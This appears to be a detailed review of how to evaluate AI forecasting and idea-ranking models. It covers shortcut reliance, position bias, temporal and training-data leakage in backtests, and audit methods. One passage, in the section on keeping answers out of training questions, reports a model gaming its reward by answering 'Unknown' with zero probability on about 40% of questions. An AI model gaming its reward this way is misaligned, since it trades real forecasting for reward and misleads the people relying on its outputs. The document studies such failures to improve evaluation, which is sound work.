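The way the pairs were sorted may also have hidden some reliance on shortcuts. If two ideas are equally specialised, the correct answer to the sorting question is "no", which puts the pair in the unsupported subset even though the shortcut wouldn't mislead a forecaster on that pair. Such pairs would raise accuracy on that subset. The losing idea also always came first in the question, so a position bias in the model doing the sorting could move pairs from one subset to the other.

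### Why a gap is not proof of a shortcut

Wen and colleagues explain the flagged hypotheses by arguing that it is inherently harder to recognise a complex or specialised idea that doesn't work. This can produce a gap even when the model isn't at fault.

Suppose the more specialised idea wins 60% of pairs and will continue to do so. A forecaster can recognise the winner from the content in half of the pairs, regardless of which idea wins. In the other half, the content doesn't help, so it picks the more specialised idea. It will be right on every pair that the specialised idea wins but on only half of those that idea loses. Its accuracy differs by 50 points between the two subsets even though it makes the best possible use of its information.

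A forecaster can also be biased without showing a gap between the subsets. Suppose an unbiased forecaster would be right on 70% of the pairs that the newer idea won and 90% of those that the older idea won, perhaps because old methods that still win tend to win by a lot. A preference for newer ideas could change many of the forecaster's answers and move both figures to 80%, leaving no gap.

Comparing pairs of similar difficulty helps, as in the recency table above, but it controls only for difficulty that researchers can measure. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot rule out the possible reliance on spurious features."

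### Results on other test sets

A shortcut that is specific to one dataset should stop working on another. Mule and colleagues tested their models on 705 pairs from fields other than language processing, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The fine-tuned Qwen3 was right in both orders on 45.67% of these pairs, compared with 77.10% on the original test set.

The new pairs were probably also harder. They included ideas with nearly equal scores, which the original dataset had excluded. They came from papers published in 2024 or later and had descriptions written by a different language model. GPT-5, which had no special training for either set, fell from 61.1% to 46.0%. This suggests that the added difficulty explains up to about half of the fine-tuned model's 31-point drop. Its 16-point lead over GPT-5 disappeared in the new fields. The fine-tuned model may have learned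 shortcuts, or it may have learned facts about language processing that don't help in other fields.

The models did better on the test set that Wen and colleagues had built. The best of them scored 67.49%, which Mule and colleagues compare with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without fine-tuning. The comparison should also include the fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which scored 77.0%, 9.5 points higher than the best of these models. The model that scored 77.10% on the original pairs scored only 63.43% on this test set.

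Mule and colleagues report a test set of 1,750 pairs and Wen and colleagues report one of 1,585, and neither paper explains the difference. The ranking holds if the larger set contains the smaller one. A score of 67.49% on 1,750 pairs means 1,181 correct answers. Even if all of these were among the 1,585 shared pairs, accuracy on those pairs would be 74.5%, still below 77.0%.

The smaller model had a harder task, though, because it was trained on leaderboard pairs, while GPT-4.1 was trained on pairs from the same pipeline as the test. Its 67.49% is therefore good evidence that some of what it learned doesn't depend on quirks in how one team wrote its descriptions. A pattern common to both datasets, such as newer methods usually winning, would still have raised its score.

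### Comparing forecasters with simple rules

Another way to look for shortcuts is to measure how well a simple rule or a weak model does on the same data. Wen and colleagues take the small gain from fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, from 45.0% to 53.7% accuracy, as a sign that the dataset has no trivial shortcuts. This is some evidence against very easy cues, but GPT-3.5-turbo may have failed to learn subtler ones that GPT-4.1 could use. A partial-input baseline, given only one of the two ideas, would test for shortcuts more directly.

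Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, tested whether a model could predict the better of two programs just by picking the more complex one. They used 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks, with the better program listed first in half the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2, with no training on such pairs, picked the better program 61.5% of the time. Always picking the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, so that rule can't explain the model's accuracy.

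Zheng and colleagues also varied the information given to the model. It scored 56.7% with the task description and code alone, 61.3% with an added report on the data, and 56.8% when the added information was irrelevant. The improvement therefore came from the report's content rather than the longer prompt. But the model had more than half of its advantage over chance without the report, and that part may have come from sound judgement of the code or from some simple cue other than complexity.

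A model that beats a simple baseline may still rely on the same cue as the baseline and extract it more accurately. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model that predicts how often papers will be cited. The best simple baseline, which combined metadata with a numerical summary of the text, reached a rank correlation of 0.53, well below the full model's. *ReviewGuard* nevertheless warns that a capable language model can infer a paper's topic, venue or prestige from its text.

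Predicting a number for each idea avoids bias from the order of options. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five recent models predict how much each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program would raise or lower its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes. Recent models can therefore predict research results to a useful degree without special training, although the task is too different to compare these results directly with GPT-4.1's 51.4%.

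This design could still contain a shortcut. The researchers asked language models to propose the changes, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it, so a forecaster might partly be guessing which effect was intended. Many changes had the opposite effect, so this strategy would often fail, but its accuracy would be a more demanding baseline than chance.

### Changing the input but not the right answer

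Researchers avoid the difficulty of interpreting subsets if they can change a feature without changing which option is better, and paraphrasing comes close to this. When Mule and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword the winning idea in each pair, the fine-tuned model's accuracy went from 77.1% to 80.4%, which was not a significant change. However, they reworded only the winners, so a preference for Gemini's style would have raised accuracy and could have hidden any drop caused by the new wording. Rewording the losing ideas as well would separate the two effects.

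Tanaka and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test on models that choose between two search algorithms. The stretching described earlier expands some parts of a problem's range of values and compresses others, but it keeps the values in the same order, and the algorithms use only that order. The researchers reran both algorithms on all 240 stretched test problems and got the same results as on the originals.

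Stretching a problem left 36 of the model's 59 input features unchanged, but its R² still fell from 0.85 to 0.23, which shows that it relied heavily on the 23 that changed. The R² of a random forest and XGBoost also fell, from 0.83 to 0.17, so the drop was not specific to neural networks.

The researchers tried two remedies, calculating the features from the ranks of the values, which stretching can't change, and adding a stretched copy of every training problem. The table gives the R² for each combination. The last column shows results on kinds of stretching that were absent from training. Models trained without stretched copies scored about the same there as in the middle column.

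| Features | Original problems | Stretched problems | Stretched problems, after training with stretched copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From values | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| From ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

An ordinary test on the original problems would have placed the rank-based features last. Giving the model both kinds of feature didn't help by itself, because the model still relied on the values. Adding more ordinary problems didn't help either. The model needed examples in which the misleading features changed and the answer stayed the same. Training on those examples lowered the R² on the original problems from 0.85 to about 0.75 for both sets of features that included values.

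The test is conclusive only for algorithms that use only the order of the values. For two algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching also changed which one did better, so a drop in accuracy could just mean that the model missed that change.

The training and test problems also came from the same 24 mathematical functions. When Tanaka and colleagues held out one function at a time, every version of the model had a negative R², meaning it did worse than always predicting the average. The fall in the full model's accuracy remained clear in their statistical analysis, but the analysis leaves open whether, on a different set of functions, a model without the misleading features would still beat the full model after stretching.

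## Event forecasters tested on questions about the past

Testing an event forecaster live means waiting for the events to resolve, which often takes months. Researchers who can't wait run a backtest, in which they choose a past date, ask about events that have resolved since, and allow the forecaster only information from before that date. The main danger is temporal leakage, in which later information reaches the forecaster anyway. A forecaster with a leaked news report can read the answer in it, whereas a model that favours newer research ideas still has to guess which idea won.

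### The Brier score

Most backtests report the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of "yes" and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

The score rewards honest probabilities. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

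*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The last term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so a forecaster does best by reporting its actual estimate. The term *q*(1 − *q*) depends on the questions. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so scores from different question sets are not comparable.

When a question has several possible outcomes, researchers usually add up the squared errors for all of them, which gives larger scores. On the test questions that Ye and colleagues used for AlphaBet, spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes scored 0.771. Their model scored 0.731 before training and 0.626 after it.

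### Questions that give away the answer

Testing forecasters only on questions that have already resolved can reveal the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* with the question of whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, which someone could reasonably have asked in 2021. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who meets the question in a 2025 backtest can deduce that the answer is no, because otherwise nobody could have graded it yet. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% of those in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark.

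If a question asks whether something will happen before 2036 and already has an answer, that answer is almost always yes. A forecaster has to suspect a backtest to deduce the answer this way, but a model trained on such questions could learn that distant deadlines go with "yes". Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed at the time of the test.

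Questions written from news reports have a different problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One question in Daily Oracle, a dataset that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news, is whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have put the probability close to zero, but the answer is yes, and the odd level of detail reveals it. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. Adding versions altered to have the opposite answer helps, but the questions remain oddly specific.

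### Predicting the answer from the question alone

Paleka and colleagues ran a partial-input baseline to measure how much a question's wording reveals about its answer. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. They gave it no news articles, and its original training ended years before the events in the questions.

| Question set | Format | Chance | Accuracy |
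|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle | Four options | 25% | Up to 80% |
| Daily Oracle method, rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts | Four options | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus | Yes or no, balanced | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold | Yes or no, balanced | 50% | 59% |

The paper contradicts itself about the first row. Its main text says the classifier scored over 80% on binary questions, while its appendix says it scored up to 80% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it details the experiment, describes a separate procedure for each format, and compares the 80% directly with the 55% on the rebuilt four-option set. If so, the classifier scored as much as 55 points above chance, rather than 30.

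The two scores of 55% also differ in how far they are above chance. The score on the rebuilt set is 30 points above chance, so better prompts did not remove the shortcuts. The score on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions before the events, is only 5 points above.

Some of the classifier's success may be legitimate. Questions about whether a minister will resign this month mostly resolve "no", and a good forecaster should know that. Balancing a dataset so that half of all answers are "yes" doesn't remove such differences between types of question. This explanation is plausible for the small margins on Metaculus and Manifold, but much less plausible for 80% on a four-option test.

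Like the baseline that saw only the second sentence of a pair, this one shows that the cues exist but doesn't show that stronger models use them. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing the benchmarks would lower the published scores.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Many forecasters can search the web, and developers usually rely on the search engine's date filter to hide pages published after the question's date. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and got pages about American politics near the top. January 6 had no special link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol that day in 2021. Even if every page is old, today's ranking can point the forecaster to whatever later became important.

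Web pages returned by a date-filtered search often contain information from after the cutoff date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the search filter set to the day the question opened. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after that day, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A language model graded the pages and agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of 134. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

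The leaks came in several forms:

- A database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
- A 2016 article was clean except for a box of related stories, which mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave 2020 as its last update described Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

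The third case shows that checking the date on the page is not enough. The fourth would be hard for any filter to detect, because the clue is that something is missing.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, different sets of these pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only the strongly leaking ones. The last figure probably exaggerates the effect in normal use. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and a real search would have mixed the few leaking pages with dozens of clean ones.

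In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) made a more realistic comparison. In September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions that were still open. For 60 of these, they repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, using date filters where the service had a suitable one. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from each set of results.

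| Search results | Questions where the results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded live (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Repeated later with date filter: Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Repeated later with date filter: Exa | 92% | 0.080 |
| Repeated later with date filter: Serper | 43% | 0.194 |

The live results can't contain information from the future. Most of the cases flagged in them were either facts already public at the time, such as a review score that had passed the threshold, or errors by the model that did the flagging. Exa's filter removed pages dated too late but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results.

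For comparison, the market's prices scored 0.176 on the 144 settled questions, and the four models that Tao and colleagues ranked scored between 0.217 and 0.244 on live evidence. The 60 questions in the table are a different set, but a developer who saw a backtest score of 0.080 might well conclude that the model was far better than the market.

### Why a drop after the training cutoff proves little

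A forecasting model without search can still have learned an event's outcome from its training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and distinguish it from leakage through the inputs. Researchers usually check for parametric leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. They take better scores on the earlier events as a sign that the model has memorized the outcomes.

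However, a model also legitimately has more information about the months around its cutoff, such as who is in office, which bills are pending and who is injured. This information goes out of date, and Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this alone can make a model fail the check. They tested five leading models without search, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. They subtracted the model's Brier score from that of human forecasters, so a higher result is better for the model. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.

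Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. Memorisation, the usual explanation, is unlikely because the outcomes did not yet exist when the models' training data ended. More likely, the human forecasters kept up with the news while the models fell further behind.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and so the shortest period in which a gap could develop. Its gap was 0.017. When Zhang and Stadie restricted the comparison to MiniMax-M3's period for all five models, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

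They also take this result as evidence that the documented cutoffs are accurate, since undisclosed training data from after the cutoffs should have preserved some of the gaps. But the check would not have detected a few extra months of training data in GPT-5, because its documented cutoff is September 2024 and the shared period starts in March 2026. Documented cutoffs can be wrong in practice. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave the correct date of a Biden–Xi meeting in mid-November, although it may have guessed from earlier reports. They regard the model's release date as the only strict limit on its training data.

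Zhang and Stadie also proved that no amount of backtest data can solve the problem. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The model may have had more up-to-date background knowledge for the earlier questions. Or its score without remembered outcomes may be 0.20 throughout, and memory lowered it by 0.05 on the earlier questions. Both explanations are consistent with the same forecasts and outcomes. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out memory either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and the model may have made up the difference by remembering outcomes.

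The measured score on questions from before the cutoff equals the score the forecaster would get without leakage, minus the effect of leakage. Scores can't exceed 1, so with the measured score of 0.15 in this example, the effect of leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85. Testing more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not narrow that range. The subset comparisons of research forecasters had a similar weakness, since a gap between subsets could come from a shortcut or from one subset having harder pairs.

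### How much a partial memory helps

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way towards the truth. Let *h* be the honest forecast, *y* the outcome and *w* the strength of the pull, from 0 for no memory to 1 for complete recall. The actual forecast is

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives

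*p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*)

The error shrinks by the factor 1 − *w*, so the squared error shrinks by (1 − *w*)². If *b* is the honest Brier loss, (*h* − *y*)², the saving is

*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b*(1 − (1 − *w*)²)

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.3, the event happens and *w* = 0.5. The forecast moves halfway to the outcome, to 0.65, and the loss falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to 0.35² = 0.1225. Even with *w* = 0.3, the loss falls by 51%.

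The reduction in loss also depends on how surprising the outcome was. With an honest forecast of 0.9 and the same pull, the loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025. This reduction of 0.0075 is 1/49 of the 0.3675 in the first case. The share of questions a model saw in training is therefore a poor measure of how much memory improves its score, because remembering a few surprising outcomes can improve the average more than remembering many expected ones.

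The formula assumes that memory always helps. If a model was trained on mistaken reports about an outcome, memory could make its forecast less accurate and worsen its score.

### Estimating the leakage

Researchers need information from outside the backtest to separate leakage from fresh knowledge. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, each with its own estimator.

The cutoff-discontinuity estimator compares a model's loss on questions from just before and just after its known training cutoff, in practice within about 90 days on each side. Legitimate knowledge goes stale gradually, so without leakage, the loss should be almost the same on both sides. The training data can reveal outcomes only from before the cutoff, so a sudden rise in the loss at that date measures leakage.

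This estimate applies only near the cutoff, and it can be too low there. Little text about events from the last few weeks before the cutoff exists by the time training data ends, so the model has had less chance to memorise their outcomes. Some events just after the cutoff were also practically decided before it, such as an election with a clear leader in the polls.

The clean-control estimator uses a second model that can't have seen the outcomes. For example, suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.15 before the cutoff to 0.22 after it, while the control's loss on the same questions rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The control's rise of 0.04 can't come from leakage, so it must reflect harder questions or staler knowledge. Subtracting it from the tested model's rise of 0.07 leaves 0.03 of leakage. Adding that to 0.15 gives the tested model an adjusted loss of 0.18 before the cutoff.

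The control can be better or worse than the tested model overall, because constant differences cancel. But its loss must rise over time at the same rate as the tested model's would without leakage. If the control is a weak model that knows little about current affairs, its loss hardly changes, and the estimate of leakage comes out too high. The same-rate condition can only be partly checked, because nobody can observe what the tested model's loss before the cutoff would have been without leakage.

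Zhang and Stadie also tried a method based on rewording the questions. It can detect some leakage but can't measure how much, and it failed their stability check on real models.

### Testing the estimators on planted leakage

To check the estimators, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They trained two copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text mixed with invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. One model's reports stated the real outcomes, and the other model got the same reports with the outcomes removed, so both gained the same background knowledge. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its reports.

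The difference between the models grew with the number of reports. The copy that saw outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 better on questions with one report, 0.04 better with 16 and 0.063 better with 64. On questions with no reports, the difference was −0.003, which is consistent with zero. With 64 reports, the advantage was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the copy that didn't see outcomes had the lowest loss, and 0.128 on the fifth where it had the highest.

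The formula for the saving predicted this pattern fairly well. Zhang and Stadie estimated *w* from how far the forecasts had moved towards the outcomes, then compared the predicted and measured savings in ten groups of questions. Seven of the ten predictions fell within the margin of error. The largest error was on the hardest questions, where the saving was smaller than predicted because the model had moved less towards the outcome.

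The cutoff estimator measured a jump of 0.052 in the copy that had seen outcomes and 0.012 in the other. At a false cutoff 120 days earlier, there was no jump in the direction of leakage. The method therefore detected the leak and dated it correctly, but overestimated its size, since the true average improvement on the questions with planted reports was 0.024.

Part of the excess arose because the answer to 83% of the planted questions was "no", which made the model more inclined to answer "no" to everything. This barely hurt its score on questions from before the cutoff, few of which resolved "yes", but lowered its score on later questions, more of which did. The jump therefore combined better scores before the cutoff with worse scores after it. For this reason, Zhang and Stadie describe a jump in a real model as the total footprint of contamination, not the amount to subtract from the model's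 score.

### Results on frontier models

Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump at the documented cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison. They also applied the clean-control estimator to five models whose scores were better before a given date, with GPT-5 as the control. None of the adjusted estimates was significantly above zero. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimate for the main model to 0.055, which illustrates the problem with weak controls.

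These results do not rule out leakage. The cutoff test could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.053 to 0.111, depending on the model. The planted leakage, which included questions with 64 reports each, produced a jump of 0.052, so a leak of that size could have gone unnoticed in all four models. In the clean-control test, the main model's cutoff was documented only as "2026", and the dividing line was July 2025. The model may therefore have been trained on outcomes from both sides of the line, and equal leakage on both sides would have cancelled out.

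The exception was GPT-5.5. For this test, Zhang and Stadie compared its backtest scores with forecasts that two related models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had submitted before the events, so those forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). In the earlier test, its jump was only 0.034 and not significant, perhaps because the comparison models there had training data up to January 2026 and could have memorized the same outcomes.

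This is reasonable evidence of leakage, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. Similar calculations at dates without a cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048 in either direction, so the method is fairly noisy. The estimate also assumes that nothing else about the two sets of forecasts changed around December 2025.

The method does detect leakage in a case where it is well documented. Relative to other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points more of the programming problems published before their own cutoffs than of those published after. Neither had a significant jump at any of the other dates tested.

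### Keeping answers out of training questions

Leakage does more damage in training than in testing, because a model rewarded for correct forecasts can learn to depend on it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write forecasting questions from about 248,000 news articles. Although they instructed it not to reveal the answers, over 40% of the questions selected for training contained the exact answer. A second model rewrote or rejected these questions, which eliminated about 90% of the leaks, and a text search removed the rest.

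To see whether the leaks mattered, Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions and, separately, on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed. The unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting than it had been before training, while the cleaned questions improved it. They suggest that the model trained on unfiltered questions learned shortcuts, such as looking for the answer in the question. With all their filters applied, 10,000 questions gave better results than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

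The reward can also create a shortcut. The questions ask for a short answer, such as a name, and a probability *q* that it is correct. The Brier-style reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, so a model can avoid a negative reward by answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero, which earns zero. A model trained on this reward alone did so for about 40% of questions. Adding a point for every correct answer cut this to about 4%. Rewarding only correct answers made the probabilities unreliable.

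### Keeping later information out

Chandak and colleagues had their model draw on a fixed archive of news articles instead of a search engine, and it gets passages only from articles published at least a month before the question resolves. The final test used 302 questions from May to August 2025, after the base model's release in April. These questions came from five news outlets that did not appear in the training data, so a model that had merely learned the habits of the training outlets should do worse on them. The trained model scored better than the much larger gpt-oss-120b on the Brier-style measure. But the test questions also came from news articles, so they share the bias towards things that happened.

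The training questions are less protected from leakage than the test questions. They cover events from January 2024 to April 2025, and the base model's developers never published its training cutoff, so the model may have been trained on some of the outcomes. Rewarding it on those questions could train it to recall outcomes instead of forecasting them. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on events after their base model's release in July 2025, and tested on events from March to May 2026. Turtel and colleagues also restrict the model's input to information from before the forecast date, and report a 27% improvement in the Brier score.

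AlphaBet learns to search as well as to forecast. Ye and colleagues prove that their reward is highest when the model finds all the relevant evidence and reports the probability which that evidence supports. The proof assumes that no outcome leaks into the evidence. If outcomes did leak, the same reward would favour a model that learned which searches turn up the leaked answers. AlphaBet's dated news archive makes such leaks less likely.

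Letting a model search the live web is riskier because the results can reveal what happened after the cutoff. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, allowed live search during training but filtered the results. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed pages and lines dated after the cutoff, and had Claude Haiku judge whether each remaining result revealed any later information. All the questions resolved after the base model's release, and the test questions resolved after all the training questions.

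On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model, so the difference between them is weak evidence about forecasting skill. The poor scores suggest that the filters let through few answers. Training also reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128.

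Filters of this kind can also remove good evidence. *OracleProto* (2026) criticises backtests that rely only on a language model's judgment to check for leaks. It also notes that the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reads the correct answer, and so could discard legitimate evidence pointing to that answer. Filtering can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues point out that a page may have supported the wrong outcome until its author updated it. The old version would have misled a forecaster at the time, but in the backtest the filter removes the page.

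### Copying the market

A forecaster that finds the current market price can do well by repeating it. The price is not a spurious feature by the definition used here, because it will continue to predict outcomes, but copying it doesn't show that a model can forecast. When Afifi and colleagues gave their models the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. Withholding the price made scores worse by 0.04 to 0.075, far more than training improved them. Models can therefore be compared fairly only if all or none of them have access to the price.

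*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the environment in which Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, keeps market probabilities out of the prompt, but they can still appear in articles. An audit in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) found the exact market price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of 1,024 evidence summaries. Four of the eight were among the 512 summaries used for the main comparison. The reward for one question could not fall below −5, so four questions could change the average difference between two models by at most 5 × 4/512, or about 0.04. The trained models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 to 0.3, so the leak could not explain their lead.

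### Lucky bets on one big event

Even a backtest without leakage can reward a strategy that won't work again, because many questions depend on the same event. In September 2024, for instance, dozens of questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips, in which a hidden fair coin first decides whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads.

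A careful forecaster who doesn't know the hidden result gives heads a 50% chance on each flip and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always gives heads a two-thirds chance averages 0.22 if the hidden coin favoured heads and 0.33 if it favoured tails. The gambler does worse on average but beats the careful forecaster half the time. If many models with different biases take the same test, the winner will probably be one whose bias happened to match the results.

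Adding more questions from the same months doesn't help, because they depend on the same hidden result. Margins of error that treat events as independent will also be too small. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods, each with its own forecast date, so that a single election or pandemic affects only one of them. Chandak and colleagues' main test covers four months, and AlphaBet's covers three.

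## How to audit a forecasting or evaluation model

Every test misses some kinds of shortcut, so an audit that relies on a single test can pass a model with a serious fault. Auditors need to use several tests and decide how to interpret the results before seeing them. The table lists the steps for auditing a model that compares two options, such as one a lab might use to choose which research idea to try first.

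| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | A score that measures the wrong task | Later changes of use |
| List suspect features | Explanations invented after the results are in | Features nobody thought of |
| Count those features in the training data | Imbalances, such as winners usually coming first | Preferences from earlier training or the architecture |
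| Run a partial-input baseline | Cues that nobody listed | Cues too subtle for a weak model, and whether the audited model uses any of them |
| Randomise and reverse the order | Position bias | Preferences that stay the same in both orders |
| Edit features | Dependence on length, style or labels | Features that nobody can change separately |
| Compare subsets | Possible reliance on features that nobody can edit | Reliance hidden by differences in difficulty |
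| Test on later data | Patterns that have since broken down, and some memorised outcomes | Shortcuts that still work |
| Monitor after release | Declining accuracy and changes to the model | Errors on options that nobody tries |

The last entry is a particular problem for the lab because, if it runs only the ideas the model prefers, it never learns whether the rejected ones would have worked. It could find out by running a small random sample of them. The lab can also send the model the same old pairs every month to check whether the model has changed under the same product name.

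### Planning the tests

An audit starts with a statement of what the model will be used for, because the use determines which features count as spurious. Recency, for example, is spurious for a lab whose ideas are all equally new. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for banks, also starts from a clear statement of purpose, and warns that even a sound model is risky if people misapply it. The guidance recommends review by independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

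Before testing each suspect feature, the auditor should write down the test, the expected direction of the effect, and how large an effect would change the decision. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats this kind of preregistration as best practice. The network is a group of government bodies that test AI, and its version of preregistration includes approving the planned experiments and a draft of the results report before the evaluators start work on the model.

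An audit's test data can also contain a shortcut. In Soumik's test of whether judges prefer longer answers, the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always picked the first answer would score (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36 for "preference for length", close to the +0.40 that Soumik measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A separate test found almost no position bias in any of the five judges, but it was easy to pass because it used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. In the formatting test, the markdown answer always came first until Soumik added pairs with the order reversed. Showing every test pair in both orders avoids the problem.

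### A worked audit

Suppose the lab has 1,000 pairs of ideas with known winners, none of them used in training. It shows the model each pair in both orders, with these results:

| Model's choices across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The better idea both times | 560 |
| The first-listed idea both times | 240 |
| The second-listed idea both times | 60 |
| The worse idea both times | 140 |

The model is right in both orders for 560 of the 1,000 pairs, so its both-orders accuracy is 56%. In another 300 pairs, its choice depends on the order, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its per-order accuracy is therefore (560 + 300/2)/1,000 = 71%.

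If the model had no tilt towards either position, those 300 pairs would split roughly evenly. The difference between the two groups, measured in standard errors, is

*z* = (240 − 60)/√300 ≈ 10.4

Chance alone seldom produces a *z* above 2, so the tilt towards the first position is real. Random errors, rather than position bias, could still account for up to about 120 of the 300 pairs, 60 in each direction, because they would add about equally to both groups. Repeating some prompts in the same order would show how much noise there is.

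Now suppose the lab had tested the model only in the order in which its old records listed the ideas, with the winner first in 70% of pairs. If this is equally true of all four groups, the model scores

0.56 + 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 74.6%

This is 3.6 points higher than the model's accuracy when the order is random. The inflation would be larger if winners came first especially often in the 240 pairs where the model picks whichever option comes first.

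The old order also makes the model look less useful than it is. A rule that always picks the first idea scores 70% on those records, and the model beats it by only 4.6 points. In random order, the rule scores 50% and the model beats it by 21 points. The model has learned a good deal about research ideas but also has a position bias, and a single score on the old records would make both hard to see.

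### Uncertainty when pairs share a source

If the 1,000 pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 71% would be about 2.2 points either way. But pairs from the same paper often share a method, a set of benchmarks and any mistakes in the labels, so a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right. With *m* pairs per paper and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the variance grows by a factor of

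1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With four pairs from each of 250 papers and *ρ* = 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The standard error is multiplied by √1.9, or 1.38, and the margin widens to 3.1 points. If the same correlation applies to the tilt, its *z* falls from 10.4 to 7.5. The answers to the two presentations of a pair are also related, so the auditor should count 1,000 pairs, not 2,000 answers.

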